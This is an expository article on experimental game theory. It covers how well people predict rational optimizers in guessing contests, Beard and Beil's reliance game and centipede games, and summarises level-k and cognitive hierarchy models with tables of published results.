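# How well people forecast the choices of rational optimizers in simple games

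## What does it mean to forecast a rational optimizer, and how can it be tested?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what several people choose. It usually assumes that each player is a rational optimizer, which always chooses what gives it the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs. Forecasting such a player means working out its choice before seeing it. In small games, a researcher can compute that choice and check whether ordinary people predict it correctly. The subject is part of the study of strategic thinking, which Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, defines as people's attempts to predict others' decisions in games.

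Forecasting rational optimizers has recently become a practical problem. Red-teamers, who look for ways an AI system can fail or be misused, often by playing the adversary, have to anticipate the choices of a system that may optimize better than they do. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and listed as an open question whether people will attribute too much or too little rationality to artificial agents. Laboratory games are very different from deployed AI systems, but the experimenters know what the best player would do, so they can tell whether a forecast is right.

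### Best responses, dominance and equilibrium

A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff (in experiments, usually money) each player receives for every combination of choices. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) ran one such game in Berlin for *The one player guessing game*. Two people, say Ann and Ben, each pick a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the other's. Each earns more the closer their own number is to two thirds of the average of the two. If Ann expects Ben to pick 60, she should pick 30, because the average is then 45 and two thirds of 45 is 30. So 30 is her best response to 60, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff if Ben picks 60. In this game the best response is always half the other player's number.

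Ben cannot pick a number above 100, so whatever he picks, Ann earns more with 50 than with any higher number, such as 70. Seventy is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other choice whatever the other players do. A weakly dominated strategy, such as turning down a free lottery ticket, is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Once every number above 50 is eliminated for both players, numbers above 25 become dominated, then those above 12.5, and so on until only 0 remains. This is called iterated elimination. Both players choosing 0 is also the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

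In games of successive moves, a player can use backward induction, which means finding the best last move first and working back to the start. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner's subjects also played Race-to-60, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total and whoever reaches 60 wins. A player who brings the total to 49 can always win, since the opponent must leave it between 50 and 59. By the same argument, a player who reaches 38 can always reach 49. Working back through 27 and 16 shows that the first player can guarantee a win by opening with 5.

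A forecast of a rational optimizer's choice is always in part a forecast of what the optimizer believes, because optimizing alone rules out few choices. If all Ben knows about Ann is that she is a rational optimizer, he can rule out only numbers above 50. He can't rule out 30, for example, because it is her best choice if she expects 60. To rule out the numbers between 25 and 50, he has to assume that she also believes he is rational, and to rule out those between 12.5 and 25, that she believes he believes she is rational. Researchers call the number of such steps depth of reasoning, and the level-k model sorts people by how many steps their choices reflect. The forecast falls to 0 only if the chain of beliefs never ends.

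### Solving the game, predicting a solver, predicting people

Someone who has seen that the eliminations end at 0 has solved the game. To predict a player who always finds the best choice, they must also attribute that solution to the other player and act on that. Predicting ordinary people is a separate skill, for which the solution can be misleading.

In Bosch-Rosa and Meissner's experiment, subjects who could find the equilibrium still misjudged their opponents. All 80 subjects first played the number game alone, each picking both numbers and collecting both payoffs, so the best choice was two zeros. Only 25 (31%) found it. When these solvers then played against another person, 24 of the 25 picked 0 again. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner calculate that a number close to 9 would have earned the most against the people actually in the room, and the solvers' expected earnings did not differ significantly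 from everyone else's.

When the experimenters asked directly for predictions, the solvers predicted other people's numbers more accurately than the non-solvers did. This is weaker evidence of insight into people than it sounds, because half of the subjects picked 0, so anyone who expected the others to play like a solver would have scored fairly well.

### Limited ability or justified doubt

Suppose Ann picks 20. She may have started from some arbitrary number, halved it a couple of times and stopped because she could reason no further. Or she may have seen that the reasoning ends at 0, doubted that Ben would see it, expected him to pick 40 and chosen the best reply. Her choice is the same in both cases, and this is the central difficulty in the field. Chen, Fong and Lin (2024) explain in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* that a person who can reason further than k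 steps will still act like a k-step reasoner when she believes that her opponent takes only k − 1. Her choices therefore give a lower bound on her ability, possibly a very loose one.

Both explanations seem to apply to many people. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (2023), at least 60% of subjects departed from the textbook assumption (everyone is rational, everyone believes so, and so on) in ways that limited ability could not account for. Yet 69% of Bosch-Rosa and Meissner's subjects failed to solve a game that had no opponent whose rationality they could doubt. The same person can have both limited ability and well-founded doubts about opponents.

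Experimenters have three remedies, which suit tests of different abilities. To test whether people can predict a solver, they can pair subjects with a computer player and tell them beforehand that it always makes the best choice, as Chen and colleagues did. Subjects then have no reason to doubt the opponent's rationality or to be kind to it, so a departure from equilibrium probably reflects a failure of reasoning.

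Researchers mostly use stated beliefs to test how well people predict other people. Subjects report their predictions and are usually paid for accuracy. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner gave each subject 19 tokens, one for every other person in the session, to distribute over 20 ranges of numbers, and paid ten cents for each token that matched somebody's actual choice. This method measures forecasts directly, but people may not act on the forecasts they report. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), whose work Bosch-Rosa and Meissner discuss, found that subjects rarely best-responded to their own stated beliefs.

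Games against oneself isolate a player's ability to solve the game. One example is the one-player version of the number game. Another comes from *Who is Strategic?* (2016) by Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle, in which subjects played 20 two-player guessing games with anonymous partners and later had to reproduce their own earlier choices or best-respond to them. The usual models, including equilibrium and level-k, fitted only 30% of these subjects, although some of the others were evidently playing strategically too.

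Chen and colleagues point out that the one-player method works only in games where the equilibrium also gives the players the highest total payoff. It fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. A person who plays both sides and collects both payoffs should cooperate with herself, so her cooperation would not show whether she had found the equilibrium. People also appear to learn from playing the one-player game. Of the 80 people who had not played it, 29% picked 0 against a partner, compared with 50% of those who had.

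### Beard and Beil's two-move game

*Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (Beard and Beil, 1994) reports an experiment on the difference between being rational and counting on someone else's rationality. The first player can either end the game, taking $9.75 and leaving the second player $3, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then chooses between taking $5, which gives the first player $10, and taking $4.75, which gives the first player $3.

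Backward induction settles the matter quickly. The second player, if the move comes, prefers $5 to $4.75. Foreseeing this, the first player should rely and collect $10. But the gain over the safe choice is 25 cents, and a second player who throws away a quarter costs the first player $6.75. If *p* is the probability that the second player chooses best, relying pays on average when

10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) ≥ 9.75, that is, when *p* ≥ 6.75/7 ≈ 0.964.

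Relying on the second player is worthwhile only if the first player is more than 96% sure that the second player will choose their own best option. *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab?* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011) compiles a table of results in which 12 of 35 first players (34%) relied on the second player. Of the 12 second players who got the move, 10 (83%) chose their best option.

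The other 23 first players may have expected a sensible reply and still been right to play safe. The 12 who relied on the second player earned $8.83 on average, 92 cents less than those who played safe. Even a first player who put the chance of a sensible reply at 95% would have been right to take the $9.75. If first players care only about average earnings, their choice shows only whether they put that chance above or below 96.4%. The choice shows even less if they dislike risk. Ending the game is the secure action, the choice whose worst possible payoff is the highest ($9.75 against $3), and a cautious person will want better odds than 96.4% before giving it up.

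Twelve second players are very few, of course. Had the true rate been exactly 96.4%, two or more bad replies in twelve would still turn up about one time in fifteen. Beard and Beil's other treatments help here, because they moved the payoffs and with them the required certainty. Wang (2025), in *Dominance-Solvable Games*, lists all seven:

| Change from the baseline | Certainty needed | First players who played safe | Relied-on second players who chose best |
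|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 66% | 83% |
| Safe choice pays the first player $9 | 85.7% | 65% | 100% |
| Safe choice pays the first player $7 | 57.1% | 20% | 100% |
| Bad reply pays the second player $3, not $4.75 | 96.4% | 47% | 100% |
| Safe choice pays the second player $6, not $3 | 96.4% | 86% | 100% |
| Second player's pay raised to $5 (safe), $9.75 (bad reply) and $10 (best reply); bad reply pays the first player $5 | 95% | 31% | 100% |
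| All amounts six times as large | 96.4% | 67% | 100% |

First players took the second player's position into account. Fewer of them played safe when a bad reply cost the second player $2 instead of 25 cents, and more did when relying on the second player deprived that player of a $6 outcome, which gave some cause for resentment. But when the safe payoff was $9, 65% of first players still played safe, even though they needed to be only 85.7% certain that the second player would choose best, and every second player who got the move did. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn (2013), in *Learning, Words and Actions*, report that across all treatments 54.5% of first players played safe, while 97.8% of the second players who were relied on chose best. These figures are much stronger evidence than the baseline for Beard and Beil's conclusion that apparently rational people are often unwilling to rely on the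 self-interest of others.

There is a further complication. Beard and Beil could observe only those second players on whom somebody had relied. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn ran the baseline again in Paris, in euros, over ten rounds with a new partner each time, and had both players choose in every round. Second players picked the better reply 81% of the time. At that rate relying brings in about €8.65 on average, so the first players, who relied in 49% of cases, did so too often if anything. Nor was envy of the first player's larger payoff the reason for the bad replies. With payoffs of €10 each for the best outcome, second players chose it 73% of the time, a difference from the baseline that was not statistically significant. (Had envy been the reason, the second players would not have been irrational at all, only optimizers of something other than their own money.)

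However, choosing a reply in advance differs somewhat from replying to a move already made. A bad reply that may never take effect is only weakly dominated, and people seem to treat it more carelessly. In a similar game by Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), which Wang also describes, the safe choice paid the first player 4. Relying on the second player paid 6 if that player chose the better reply and 0 otherwise, so it paid more on average if the better reply was more than two-thirds likely. When the players saw a table of payoffs and chose simultaneously, 80% of second players picked the better reply, but only 43% of first players relied on them. When the players moved in turn, the figures were 98% and 92%. In the simultaneous version, relying would have paid 4.8 on average against a sure 4. Undue pessimism about the other player is therefore a reasonable explanation for first players'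 caution here, unlike in Beard and Beil's baseline, though dislike of risk is another.

A first player may also play safe without having made any forecast. In *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment*, Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016) distinguish people with a limited ability to best-respond from people who deliberately play safe because they are in doubt. In *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2015) used Beard and Beil's baseline payoffs and found that first players relied on a human partner in 49% of choices, and in 77% when the partner was a computer that they were told would always choose the better reply. Doubt about the partner cannot explain the remaining 23%. Eye-tracking work by Polonio and colleagues, which Hanaki and his co-authors cite, suggests one possible reason, which is that some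 people never look at the other player's payoffs.

### When rationality leaves the choice open

Beard and Beil's game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the first player plays safe and the second player intends the bad reply. Neither gains by changing course alone, since the second player never gets to move and the intended reply doesn't affect the payoffs. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium, because the bad reply would be a mistake if the second player did get to move. In many games, such reasoning doesn't single out one equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on an empty road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and their rationality doesn't determine which they will do. Bicchieri argues more generally, in *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements*, that unless the players have dominant strategies, each will play her part in an equilibrium only if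 she believes that the others will play theirs, and that an intelligent player must realize she has no ground for this belief. In a game that people play once and simultaneously, every undominated choice remains possible. A forecaster needs to know the local custom to predict which side the drivers will choose, and can otherwise give at best a probability for each side.

In games of pure conflict, optimal play can itself be random. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the faces match and loses a dollar if they don't. An opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, so in the only equilibrium each player shows heads or tails at random with equal probability. Even a perfect forecaster can give only a 50% chance to either face of the next coin, and will be right no more often than a forecaster who understands nothing. A forecaster can still predict the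 value of the game, the average payoff each player can guarantee by best play, which here is zero.

Even the 50% depends on more than the player's rationality. March explains that every option in an equilibrium mixture yields the same expected payoff, so a player whose opponent mixes correctly would lose nothing by showing heads every time. An experimenter who wants to mark single predictions right or wrong must therefore choose the game carefully. Chen and colleagues used only games that iterated elimination solves completely, because a fully rational computer player's actions in those games are unambiguous.

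## How many steps ahead do people reason in number-guessing contests?

Ann and Ben's game is a small variant of the beauty contest, a standard experiment on depth of reasoning. Any number of people can play. Each picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to *p* times the average wins a fixed prize, while the others get nothing. Everyone knows *p*, usually 2/3, beforehand. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers chose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and won by coming closest to the average choice. A reader does best by predicting what the other readers will pick instead of following her own taste, knowing that they are doing the same.

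The average cannot exceed 100, so with *p* = 2/3 the target cannot exceed 66.7. Choosing 66.7 therefore weakly dominates choosing any higher number. If everyone drops those higher numbers, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating the step lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8. After *k* rounds of elimination, nothing above 100 × (2/3)^*k* remains. The limit falls below 1 after twelve rounds, but eliminating every number except 0 takes infinitely many.

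Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gives a shorter proof that zero is the only equilibrium. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which somebody picked a positive number, and take the highest number that anyone picks. The target must lie below it, so whoever picks it could improve the chance of winning by going lower, which is impossible in an equilibrium. (If players may pick only whole numbers, everyone picking 1 is an equilibrium too.)

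### Level-k guesses and Nagel's classroom experiments

The level-k model starts with a level-0 player who picks either at random or the obvious midpoint, so the expected guess is 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player expects 22.2 and picks 14.8. A level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*. These guesses differ from the limits produced by elimination, which starts from the highest number anyone could pick rather than from a hunch about what people will pick.

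Nagel ran the game with students in Bonn, 15 to 18 at a time, for a prize of 20 marks (about $13). In the four sessions with *p* = 2/3, the 67 students averaged 36.7 in the first round, with a median of 33, and none picked 0. The best guess would have been about 25. A student who expected everyone else to be a rational optimizer and picked 0 would have missed by about as much as one who picked 50. With *p* = 1/2, the average was 27 and the best guess was about 13.5.

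At each multiplier, almost half the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and only 6–10% were at level 3 or beyond. The best guess fell within the level-2 band both times, so students who reasoned two steps made nearly the best guess against their classmates. However, the levels leave many guesses unexplained, since about 40% of those at *p* = 2/3 fell outside the bands around levels 0 to 3.

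Nagel's sessions with *p* = 4/3 help to show how the students were thinking, because no choice in this game is dominated and so there is nothing to eliminate. Students could still start from 50 and reply repeatedly, which gives 66.7, then 88.9, then 100. Their median choice was 66, close to the first of these replies. In all three versions of the game, the students seem to have guessed what the others would pick and replied to that once or twice.

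The same students played four rounds, and after each round they saw all the numbers on the blackboard. Two thirds of each session's average, which is the number they were trying to hit, fell quickly:

| Session (*p* = 2/3) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.5 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 13.5 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 24.3 | 17.7 | 11.1 | 5.8 |

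The students' guesses fell from round to round because their starting point fell, not because they were reasoning more deeply. Nagel measured their steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and found that two steps remained the most common depth throughout. She also found a simpler rule that fitted 73% of the adjustments on average: students who had guessed too far below the previous round's average went less far below the latest average next time, and students who had not gone far enough went further. A group can therefore approach the equilibrium even if none of its members has worked it out.

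The equilibrium guess can still be well off the target when most people guess close to it. In one of the *p* = 1/2 sessions, the median guess in the fourth round was 0.57, but a few high guesses pulled the average up to 13 and the target to 6.5.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-k player believes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does, and this belief becomes less accurate the further she reasons. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) replaces this assumption. Its *k*-step player believes that the others take anywhere from 0 to *k* − 1 steps, and she knows the relative proportions of those lower types. She overlooks people who reason as far as she does or further.

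The model also assigns a share of people to each number of steps. The share who take *k* steps is e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!, a Poisson distribution in which τ (tau) is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues chose this form because each further step strains working memory more, so the share of people who manage one more step should shrink increasingly fast.

With τ = 1.5, for example, there are 1.5 one-step players for every zero-step player. A two-step player therefore expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to pick 33.3. That makes an average of 40, and her reply is 26.7. The same calculation for further steps gives:

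| Steps | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The average guess in this population is 33.5, so the target is 22.3. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who reason more steps ahead have more accurate beliefs about other people, so their guesses converge on 22.3. In the level-k model, their guesses keep falling towards 0, and they lose.

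When Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of beauty-contest data, the estimates averaged 1.6 but ranged from 0 to 4.9. Their data come from unusually varied players, and the last column below adds the guess that would have been best against each pool as a whole:

| Players | Number | Average guess | Two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | 73 | 42.6 | 28.4 |
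| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 25.3 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 24.7 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 15.3 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 15.3 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 12.7 |

Game theorists most often chose zero, which was too low even against other game theorists. Higher stakes may also lead people to reason more steps ahead. In a version whose equilibrium is 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a person roughly doubled the estimate of τ, the average number of steps people reason, though only 14 people played for the higher amount.

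### When the equilibrium forecast nearly wins

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt's *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"* (1998) introduces the game with a story about a long, thin country like Chile. Developers choose where on the coast to build resorts, and planners then put an airport at the average location of all the attractions, including some natural ones at the northern tip. The developer closest to the airport gets a bonus. The natural attractions pull the average north, so each developer wants to build somewhat north of the others, and if they all reason this through, they all build at the tip.

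In another experiment, people played in groups of seven with several multipliers (*p*). The 69 players with *p* = 0.7 guessed 38.9 on average, so the target was about 27. The 67 players with *p* = 0.9 averaged 49.4, so the target was about 44. These results resemble Nagel's. In two other versions, the numbers ran from 100 to 200 and the multiplier was above 1, so the equilibrium was 200. With *p* = 1.3, the average guess was 150, the midpoint of the range, so the target was 195. Someone who had forecast perfectly rational opponents and picked 200 would have come very close to the target.

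In this version, doubts about other people hardly justify a guess of 150. A player who thinks the others are choosing at random should expect them to average 150 and should pick 195. A guess of 150 makes sense only if she expects an average of about 115. Most of these players evidently did not take even one step. Camerer and colleagues remark that people have trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers when *p* is above 1, though they learn quickly. How far people reason therefore depends on details that don't change the logic of the game.

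### Three newspaper contests

Five minutes in a classroom may be too short to show how far ahead people can reason. In *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compare laboratory results with three contests run in newspapers and magazines in 1997, where readers had a week or two to think and could consult anyone. The *Financial Times* contest drew 1,476 entries with an average of 18.9. The winning number was 13, and the prize was two business-class air tickets to New York or Chicago. The contest in the Spanish business daily *Expansión* drew 3,696 entries with an average of 25.5. The winning number was 16.99, and the prize was about $800. The contest in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* drew 2,728 entries with an average of 22.1. The winning number was 14.7, and the prize was about $600.

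The most popular numbers were again those near 33 and 22, and the equilibrium. About 13% of readers chose the equilibrium, compared with none of the Bonn students in their first round. Longer thinking time probably explains some of this difference, since about 7% of Spanish undergraduates chose the equilibrium when they could take the problem home for a week. But readers who enter a mathematical contest are also an unusual group. The *Financial Times* instructions also included a worked example in which 20 won, which may have steered its readers towards low numbers.

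Many readers explained their guesses, and these comments are better evidence about forecasting than the numbers alone. Nagel and colleagues randomly sampled 50 *Spektrum* entrants who had described the whole chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium. Of these, 21 picked a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 saw that most people would not follow the chain to its end and guessed higher, but 19 of them stayed below 10, and the winning number was 14.7. So people who had solved the game overestimated how many others would solve it, even when they tried to allow for those who wouldn't. Nagel and colleagues call the extreme form of this mistake false consensus, the assumption that other people reason the way you do.

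Some readers did much better by testing how people actually played rather than reasoning more steps ahead. Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants reported that they had tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes before sending in a number. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, a range that contains all three winning numbers, compared with 14% of all entrants. One man ran his own internet contest with 150 participants, where 14.81 won. He submitted 14.2 to the magazine and narrowly missed the prize.

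### A two-player version in which beliefs do not matter

This evidence does not settle whether people stop after one or two steps because they cannot go further or because they do not expect others to. A contest with two players and a single prize removes this ambiguity, because no belief about the opponent can make a positive number a better choice than 0. Let the two numbers be *x* and *y*, with *x* the lower. Their average is (*x* + *y*)/2, and the target is two thirds of that, (*x* + *y*)/3. The target is below the average, so it is closer to *x*, and the lower number always wins. A player who picks 0 therefore wins against any positive number and shares the prize against another 0, while a player who picks a positive number loses to any lower number. So 0 weakly dominates every other number.

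This holds only because the winner takes everything, which was not the case in Ann and Ben's game. The argument also fails with three players. Against opponents who pick 10 and 90, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2 and loses to the 10, while a guess of 20 wins.

Even so, *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) reports that most players in Grosskopf and Nagel's two-player experiments (2008) picked numbers above zero in the early rounds. Camerer and colleagues tried the two-player game on 24 students at Pasadena City College, a community college, and 24 at Caltech. The Pasadena students averaged 54.2 and most often picked 50, which is about what blind guessing would produce. At Caltech the most common choice was 0, but the average was 21.7. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts these choices poorly. It implies that everyone who takes at least one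 step of reasoning will pick 0. At τ = 1.5 that would be 78% of players, and Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that the real share is much lower.

A person who picks 50 in this game may have misunderstood the rules, or may not have noticed that with only two players her own number accounts for half the average. Both are failures of ability in a broad sense, and neither depends on how clever she thinks her opponent is. Most subjects failed to solve Bosch-Rosa and Meissner's one-player game, which also suggests that people make mistakes unrelated to their beliefs about an opponent.

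### Changing what people believe about their opponents

Agranov and colleagues ran the same two-thirds game with three kinds of opponents. Students played in university classes, with eight players to a group and a $10 prize. In one version, 91 undergraduates played against each other. In another, 99 undergraduates each faced seven economics graduate students who had already played among themselves and whom the instructions described as trained in such games. In a third, 85 undergraduates each faced seven computers that drew numbers at random.

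The random computers give a clean test of ability, because every player knows that their expected average is 50. Allowing for the effect of the player's own number on the average, the best guess is 31.8, even for someone who could reason ten steps. Agranov and colleagues counted any guess from 30 to 37 as correct, and 49% of the undergraduates guessed in that range. The other half apparently could not reason even one step, although the instructions had told them exactly how their opponents would behave.

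Students who could reason at least one step ahead adjusted their guesses to their opponents. The average guess fell from 35.1 against fellow undergraduates to 28.6 against graduate students, and 10% guessed below 1, which nobody had done against fellow undergraduates. A further experiment showed that not all students adjusted this way. In it, 54 students made eight guesses each, one for each mix of seven opponents, from all computers to all graduate students. About 43% lowered their guesses steadily as graduate students replaced computers, from an average of 34.3 to 16.2. Another 44% raised and lowered their guesses without any pattern, and averaged about 45 whoever they faced.

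The guess of 16.2 is a good reply to graduate students who average about 25, so even the responsive students did not expect trained economists to play the equilibrium or come near it. They were probably right not to, since the economics PhDs in Camerer and colleagues' data averaged 27.4.

These results conflict with a literal reading of either model, because in both, nobody considers an opponent who reasons further than they do. The undergraduates could evidently imagine such opponents and respond to them. Agranov and colleagues fix the level-k model by assuming that a student treats all graduate students as one level above her own. A level-2 student, who would normally pick 22, then expects them to pick about 14 and picks 9.5 herself. This makes the model usable again, but a level measured against one set of opponents then partly reflects those opponents' reputation.

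Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, counts Alaoui and Penta (2016) among the studies in which players as a group reason further when they hear that their opponents are sophisticated. A later paper by Alaoui and Penta also found people who had reached the limit of their ability. So some people stop because of what they believe about their opponents, while others can't reason any further, and Jin's own experiment gives some idea of the proportions.

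Jin used four-player ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. The fourth player has a dominant strategy, so the others can work back from it. When everyone moves at once, a player may stop after two steps because she doubts that the next player will work out what the player after that will do. Jin then let the next player move last, after seeing the others' choices. That removes the doubt, because the next player only has to respond to them. The first player still has to reason through the same chain, so any failure can only come from limited ability.

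Of the 50 people who had reasoned two steps when everyone moved at once, 21 failed this test and 21 passed. Of the 39 who had reasoned three steps, 20 failed and 15 passed. The rest fit neither group. Among the two-step reasoners, those who passed scored much better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong.

### Is a level a stable trait?

Level-k models fit guesses partly because researchers choose the levels after seeing the guesses. Almost any number below 50 is close to what some level predicts, and a person who picks 22 may have reasoned two steps or may just like the number. If a level describes how someone thinks, it should carry over from one game to another.

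Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, ran one of the more lenient tests of this idea. Online subjects played the beauty contest at six values of *p* between 0.3 and 1, without learning any results in between. The analysis allowed for players who start from numbers other than 50 or who expect the others to be on a mix of levels. If a player reasons in steps from any fixed starting point, her guess must be 0 when *p* is 0 and rise with *p*, at a slope that never decreases. For instance, a level-2 player who starts from 50 should pick 12.5 at *p* = 0.5, 24.5 at *p* = 0.7 and 50 at *p* = 1.

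Only about a quarter of the players fitted the pattern. The true share of step-by-step reasoners may be lower still, because people could produce the pattern without reasoning that way. But the players were online workers on a base fee of 25 cents plus a chance of $50 in each game, and some may not have thought very hard. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had more success with 16 two-person guessing games in a laboratory, where level-k reasoning accounted for a significant share of the subjects' departures from equilibrium, though they also left 33 of their 88 subjects unclassified.

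There is even less evidence that a person's level stays the same when the type of game changes. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, compared people's levels in two-person guessing games with their levels in undercutting games, another family of simple games. Agranov and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper as evidence of little support for stable levels across games, and suggest that this may be partly because many people answer without any pattern. According to Jin, some of Georganas and colleagues' subjects adjusted to stronger opponents in the undercutting games but not in the guessing games. Jin also reports that none of four ability tests predicted a person's level well, although scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did predict earnings.

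Averages over many people are steadier. When Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to some 60 other games, mostly small matrix games, half of the estimates of τ, the average number of steps, lay between 0.98 and 2.21, with a median of 1.55. A forecaster who assumes that a new crowd will average about one and a half steps in a new game will often be roughly right about the crowd, but will have very little idea what any particular member will do.

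## Do people foresee play that has to be worked out from the end backwards?

Unlike guessing contests, games in which players take turns call for backward induction. To predict a rational optimizer's next move, a forecaster has to start from the last possible move, which the game may never reach, and work back through every earlier turn to the current one. Much of the research on whether people can do this uses the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. The game got its name because the original version had a hundred moves.

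### How the centipede game works

Red and Blue start with two pots of money, one holding 40 cents and the other 10 cents. Red moves first and can take or pass. If she takes, she gets the larger pot, Blue gets the smaller one, and the game ends. If she passes, both pots double and Blue has the same choice. The four-move version has these payoffs:

| Turn | Who decides | Red gets if the decider takes | Blue gets if the decider takes |
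|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Blue | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | Red | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Blue | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At turn 4, Blue gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. Red can foresee this at turn 3, so she takes $1.60 rather than pass and get 80 cents. Blue can foresee that at turn 2, so he takes 80 cents rather than pass and get 40. At turn 1, Red would get 40 cents by taking and 20 by passing, so backward induction leads her to take immediately. The two players get 50 cents in total, when they could have had $8.

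McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested this with students and found that the first player rarely took at once. It happened in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with higher stakes, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*. Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science, described the experiment in *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994). The 138 students played in seven sessions, and each Red player met each Blue player only once, so nobody could use what they had learned about a particular opponent. Most four-move games ended after one or two passes, and players became more likely to take as a game went on. One student took at every opportunity, and nine never took.

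Passing was often profitable. One student left with $75 after less than an hour, whereas taking immediately in all ten games would have earned $7, including the $3 show-up fee. But games tended to end earlier as a session went on. Cox and James repeated the experiment in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) and found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

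### When passing follows from a good forecast

Suppose Red cares only about her own money and plans to take at turn 3 if she gets the chance. Let *q* be the probability that Blue passes at turn 2. Passing at turn 1 pays at least as well as taking when

1.60*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.40, that is, when *q* ≥ 1/7 ≈ 0.14.

The same threshold applies at turns 2 and 3, because the pots double each time. Taking is the safe action, but a selfish player should pass if they think there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the opponent will depart from backward induction and pass back. In Beard and Beil's game, by contrast, the first player had to be 96% sure that the other player would choose well before relying on them.

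McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that this suspicion comes from a small number of altruists, who pass because passing makes the total larger. Suppose that one player in twenty is an altruist. That is well short of the one in seven that a selfish Red needs to justify passing, but a selfish Blue may also pass at turn 2, in the hope that Red will pass again and let him take $3.20 instead of 80 cents. He can't do this every time, because Red would then learn nothing from his pass and would take at turn 3. In equilibrium, he passes about 32% of the time, which makes one in seven of the Blues who pass an altruist. Counting the altruists, Blue passes at turn 2 about 35% of the time, so even a selfish Red should pass at turn 1.

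This model fitted the students' choices well, but a second experiment gave evidence against it. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) kept the total money fixed. As Engineering & Science describes it, the pots began equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. An altruist has no reason to pass, since passing adds no money and makes the split less equal. Yet over half of the games went beyond the first move, though they ended soon after.

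The researchers then tried a model in which everyone makes mistakes, makes fewer of them when they are costly, and knows that others make them too. In this model, a selfish player may pass, hoping that their opponent is careless. The model fitted both experiments without assuming that any players were altruists. It makes little difference to Red whether Blue passes out of kindness or carelessness, as long as Red judges the probability of a pass about right.

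### Asking players what they want and expect

Choices alone can't show whether a player has judged that probability correctly. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, therefore asked players how much they valued each possible outcome and what they expected their opponent to do. They played one of three six-turn centipede games four times, each time with a new opponent, and answered these questions in the last two rounds. The payoffs differed in how much a pass put at risk. The third column below gives the chance of a return pass that a selfish first player would need at turn 1:

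| Version | What a first pass risks and may gain | Chance needed | How games ended in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Lose $1, gain $5 | 17% | Nobody took in the first three turns |
| High risk | Lose $2, gain $1 | 67% | Over two thirds ended within two turns |
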